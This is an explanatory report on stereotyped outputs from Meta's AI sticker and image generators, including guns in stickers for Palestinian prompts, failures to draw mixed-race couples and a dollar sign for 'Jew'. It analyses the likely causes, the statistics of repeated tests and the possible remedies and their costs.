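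Critics could also point to a study, commissioned by Meta and published in September 2022, of the company's conduct during an earlier round of fighting in Gaza in May 2021. In the passage that Metro quoted, the study found that Meta's actions "appear to have had an adverse human rights impact" on Palestinian users, including on their freedom of expression and freedom from discrimination. Arab News left out the qualifier "appear" and wrote that Meta's content policies had "violated" Palestinians' rights.

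The study dealt with the moderation of posts, so it isn't evidence of how an image model behaves. But Meta had learned from it, a year before the stickers launched, that its products could fail Palestinians in particular. Testing a few prompts containing the word "Palestinian" would have been an obvious precaution.

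## Possible causes of the difference, and two later cases at Meta

Meta is not known to have published an explanation of why its sticker generator drew guns for Palestinian prompts. Its statement to the news site Mashable matched the one it gave the Guardian and named no cause. Given the generator's published design, a gun could have entered the image at only a few points.

Mashable also ran the prompts itself, unlike most outlets. Silva reported in *WhatsApp under fire for AI-generated sticker responses to ‘Palestine’* that "Palestinian" now returned four people without weapons, one of them holding flowers. Results for "Palestine" included a peace sign over the flag, and "Muslim boy Palestinian" returned four smiling boys. Several other users tried the same prompts and got no weapons either.

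Silva's own results for these prompts total 12 stickers. If the generator had still been drawing a gun a quarter of the time, the chance of seeing none would have been $0.75^{12}$, or about 3%, compared with 28% if it had been drawing one a tenth of the time. So either Meta had already changed something, or guns had always been rarer than the screenshots suggested.

### Associations from the training data

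The guns most likely came from the training data. If many pictures captioned "Palestinian" showed fighters, the model might add a rifle to a prompt that didn't mention one.

The war that began in October 2023 can't have been the original source of the difference, because Meta had released the model in September. Meta also said at the launch that the delay between training and release leaves recent events out of the data, so whatever the model first learned about Palestinians came from older pictures.

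*Text-to-Sticker* (Sinha, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the sticker model, describes two steps that could have preserved or strengthened such an association. The researchers gathered sticker images by hashtag, then used CLIP to discard those that fit their captions badly. If CLIP already linked Palestinians with guns, this filter would have favored pictures that matched the stereotype. The researchers also kept the text encoders frozen, so training could not remove any link between "Palestinian" and violence from the encoders. Nobody outside Meta has tested either possibility on this model.

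A learned association would explain why guns appeared across different wordings. It explains the "Israel army" results less well, because pictures of soldiers so often include rifles that the model should have drawn them there too. The sticker training may have softened the soldiers. Many of its prompts paired people and animals with 36 common emotions, and a model trained on expressive cartoon figures may tend to draw soldiers smiling. But "boy" was one of the nouns in those prompts, so the same training should have softened the Palestinian boy too.

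### Details added by prompt rewriting

The guns could also have come from the small language model that rewrites prompts. Sinha and colleagues gave it several examples of rewritten prompts and let it "improvise another example" for the user's prompt. When that prompt is a single word such as "Palestine", nearly everything in the picture is improvised. If the rewriter turned that word into "a young man with a rifle and a Palestinian flag", the image model would draw a rifle even if it had no bias of its own.

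If prompt rewriting caused the difference, it should affect short prompts most and make results vary between tries. The results did vary, but random starting noise would also cause that. In October, 404 Media reported that an Instagram translation error had produced "terrorists" from a profile containing "Palestinian". That makes a biased rewriter plausible, though the translation system is a different program. Meta could check this explanation by reading the rewritten prompts, if it kept them.

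### Filters and fixes that cover only some groups

An uneven filter could explain why the Israeli stickers had no guns, though a filter can't add a gun to a picture. If the model tended to draw both groups with guns, and Meta had noticed and corrected only the Israeli results, even Israeli soldiers would appear unarmed, as they did.

Silva found that "Hamas" returned no stickers, which is one sign that the system handled some terms from the conflict differently. The block is easy to defend because the United States and the European Union list Hamas as a terrorist organization, and it isn't clear whether it existed before the Guardian's report. There is no evidence of a special rule for Israeli prompts, and the swords in one of the Guardian's army stickers suggest that no thorough weapons check applied to them.

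### Chance

Silva also tried a closely matched pair of prompts that the Guardian did not report testing. One of the four stickers for "Palestinian army" showed a gun, and none of the four for "Israeli army" did, although one showed a person driving a military vehicle. A single gun among eight stickers could easily have appeared for either prompt by chance, so this pair is no evidence of a difference.

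The original results are harder to dismiss. In the Guardian article *WhatsApp's AI shows gun-wielding children when prompted with 'Palestine'*, Bhuiyan (2023) wrote that results varied between users but that the newspaper had verified the guns through screenshots and its own tests. Chance can explain why some users saw a gun and others didn't, but not why the generator would add one to a prompt that named only a people or a place.

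The most plausible explanation is therefore that the image model or the rewriter had learned to associate Palestinians with weapons, and that chance made the contrast with Israel look absolute. An uneven filter may have contributed, but there is little evidence of one.

### Biased pictures and biased intent

The stickers are good evidence that the output was biased, but not that racist criteria had gone into the algorithm, as Faruqi charged. Proving intent would require evidence such as a filter rule, a guideline for raters or an internal message that singled out Palestinians, and no such document is public.

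Critics also made a more modest argument, that such faults kept recurring. The Middle East Institute, a research organization in Washington, connected the stickers with "repeated mysterious 'technical glitches'" that had disadvantaged Palestinians on Meta's platforms. Because careless testing would also produce repeated faults, they are weak evidence of malice and better evidence of carelessness, for which a company is responsible even if no one meant harm.

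### April 2024: two people of different races

Meta's next widely reported failure involved its general image generator, which users could reach through Instagram's direct messages. The Verge's *Meta’s AI image generator can’t imagine an Asian man with a white woman* (2024) described dozens of attempts by the reporter Mia Sato to generate a picture of an Asian person with a white partner or friend. Apart from prompts that specified South Asians, only one attempt worked. In the others, the generator made both people Asian.

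Sato's count is unlikely to be due to luck. If "dozens" means at least 24 attempts, one success puts the true success rate below about 21% at 95% confidence. The figure is rough because the prompts differed, but it is far more informative than four stickers.

CNN got similar results the next day, according to an excerpt published by America's Black Holocaust Museum, *Meta's AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*. A request for a Black woman with a white husband produced images of Black couples. After many attempts, CNN got images of a white man with a Black woman and a white man with an Asian woman.

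Part of this may be an ordinary weakness in drawing two different things at once. At the 2023 launch, Meta had warned that a prompt for a pen and a pencil might return two pens or two pencils. But that weakness alone should sometimes have made both people white, and neither Sato nor CNN described a failure of that kind. The generator seems to have given "white" less weight than "Asian" or "Black", probably because people rarely write "white" when they caption photographs of white people, which left the model few examples of the word applied to a person.

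Replacing "white" with "Caucasian" in the prompt didn't help, but "African American friend" worked better than "Black friend". The generator also added what looked like bindis and saris to South Asian women when Sato hadn't asked for them. This is the closest parallel to the Palestinian stickers, because in both cases naming a group led the generator to add an object the user hadn't mentioned, though a sari is much less hostile than a rifle.

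Sato tried the prompts again the next day. The Verge's *AI-generated Asians were briefly unavailable on Instagram* (2024) reported that even "Asian man in suit" and "Asian woman smiling" returned an error message. Replacing "Asian" with "Latino" or "African American" in the "suit" prompt also returned an error. A colleague got the same error when prompting for Asian people. Forty minutes later, simple prompts worked again, but "Asian man and white woman" still produced two Asian people.

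Meta may have briefly blocked prompts that named certain races, or the tool may have been failing for everyone. A prompt that named no race, such as "man in suit", would have helped to show which, but the article doesn't mention one. Meta never answered Sato's questions.

### August 2024: the word "Jew"

The sticker generator produced offensive stickers again in August 2024. Jewish Insider's *WhatsApp’s AI-powered sticker generator advances antisemitic stereotypes* reported that the prompt "Jew" returned a man holding a dollar sign. His skin color and clothing changed on repeated tries, but the dollar sign stayed. The prompts "Christian" and "Muslim" returned no negative stereotypes.

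These prompts are nearly ideally matched, since each is a single word for the followers of a religion. The article doesn't report how many times anyone typed them. Still, money kept appearing while the other details changed, which looks like a strong association. A rewriter that added details freely would probably not add money every time.

Jewish Insider wrote that Meta's language model Llama 3 powered the stickers, and quoted a technology investor, Grant Silow, who wondered where Llama 3 had gone wrong. Llama 3 produces text, not images, so it could have caused the dollar sign only if it rewrote or otherwise processed the prompt. The image model could equally have added it.

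The harmless results for "Muslim" are weak evidence that "Palestinian", rather than "Muslim", caused the rifle to appear in November 2023, because Meta could have changed the tool in the nine months between the two sets of results.

| | November 2023 | April 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | WhatsApp stickers | Image generator in Instagram messages | WhatsApp stickers |
| Fault | Guns for Palestinian prompts | White partners and friends drawn as Asian or Black | A dollar sign for "Jew" |
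| Repetition | Several users, number of tries not given | Dozens of tries by The Verge, more by CNN | Repeated tries, number not given |
| Best comparison | "Palestine" and "Israel" | Different words for the same races | "Jew", "Christian" and "Muslim" |
| Meta's reply | Aware of the issue and addressing it | No explanation to The Verge | An apology and a claim to have fixed it |

The harms differ in kind. The guns portrayed Palestinians as fighters during a war, and the dollar sign repeated the old slander that Jews are greedy. The April failure was mainly an omission, since people in mixed couples could not get a picture that looked like them.

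Meta's reply in August was the best of the three. A spokesperson told Jewish Insider, "we apologize for the error", and said Meta had fixed the fault as soon as the company identified it. The spokesperson didn't explain what caused the fault or describe the fix, and the article reports no later test.

Both later cases make it more likely that learned associations put the guns in the stickers, and less likely that chance did, because the faults persisted across repeated attempts. They are also some evidence against the idea that Meta had designed its tools to demean Palestinians, since similar faults affected Asian and Jewish people. And they suggest that Meta was fixing stereotypes one group at a time. After the public complaints of November 2023, an obvious next step would have been to check short prompts naming other peoples and religions, with "Jew" among the first.

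### Remedies and their costs

Blocking a word is the fastest fix, but it also stops harmless requests. The errors on Sato's second day of testing had that effect, whatever caused them. For a while, people could not make a picture of an Asian man in a suit.

Rewriting prompts is gentler but can overcorrect. VentureBeat called Meta's trouble with mixed couples the reverse of Gemini's problem that February, when Google's tool drew people of various races as Nazi-era German soldiers and Google paused its generation of images of people. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for prompts where a range made no sense. Meta could overcorrect in the same way if it added "peaceful" to every prompt about Palestinians, because a user might have good reason to depict the war. Meta also acknowledged that a change to the model can make an existing rewriting rule less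 effective, so engineers must retest the rules after each update.

Rebalancing the training data deals with the cause more directly. Meta would add ordinary pictures of Palestinians, or give the armed ones less weight. Someone would have to decide what balance is fair, and identifying people's ethnicity or religion in photographs raises privacy problems. Retraining also costs money. The stage that used the hashtag images took about 19,200 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, according to Sinha and colleagues, which is roughly $38,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Repeating Emu's original training on 1.1 billion images would cost far more.

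It would take less work to widen the set of prompts that human raters judged. Those prompts used eight general nouns for people, such as "boy" and "teen". Combining the eight nouns with the 36 emotions and 20 nationalities or religions would add 5,760 prompts to the roughly 26,000 that Meta already used, an increase of about a fifth. Meta would also need to ask the raters whether the picture contained anything offensive that the prompt hadn't requested.

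Checking finished pictures would help more with guns than with money. A dollar sign is harmless in most stickers and becomes offensive because of the word that produced it. A classifier would need both the prompt and the picture to catch that.

Testing matched prompts before release is the best value of these measures, because it can reveal a fault before any user sees it. The number of images depends on how rare a fault the company wants to find. If testers see no bad picture in $n$ tries, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

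$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred clean images for a prompt therefore rule out a fault that appears more than 1% of the time, and 3,000 rule out one that appears more than 0.1% of the time. A company can easily generate that many, but reviewing them is harder. Software that counts guns would miss the dollar sign, so people who know the stereotypes about each group have to look at a large share of the images. Meta would still have to choose one of the other remedies for any fault the testing found.

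### The image model behind the stickers today

WhatsApp users could still make AI stickers from typed prompts in January 2026, where the feature was available (India TV, 2026). It is unclear which model now generates them. Social Media Today reported in December 2025 that WhatsApp's improved image generation used partnerships with Midjourney and Flux, two non-Meta image generators. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) then announced that the company's own new model would generate images in WhatsApp chats with its assistant, at first in a limited number of countries. The announcement doesn't mention stickers, so they may use Muse Image, a partner's model or some version of Emu.

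If stickers move to Muse Image, the old tests will be of little use in judging them. Muse Image works with a second model, Muse Spark, to plan a picture and look up current information on the web before drawing. This could correct an outdated stereotype or bring current war news into a picture of a Palestinian child. Personalization may complicate testing further. Meta's help page on image generation says that a user's age, gender and interests help personalize interactions with its AI, so two people who type the same prompt may get different pictures for reasons other than chance.

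Meta discloses somewhat more about Muse Image's training data than it did about Emu's, because European Union law requires a public summary. *Muse Image* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, gave that summary 53% for transparency (a C) and 50% for usefulness (a D+). The section on data collected from the web scored only 24% for usefulness. The assessors' notes refer to a different model at one point, apparently because of a copying error, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

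Meta is no more open about its language models, one of which may rewrite prompts. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which covers Llama 4, gave the company no credit for disclosing the subjects of its training data or how it processes that data. It also found no disclosure that any outside party had direct access to the data. A researcher would need that access to count how often the word "Palestinian" appears alongside guns.
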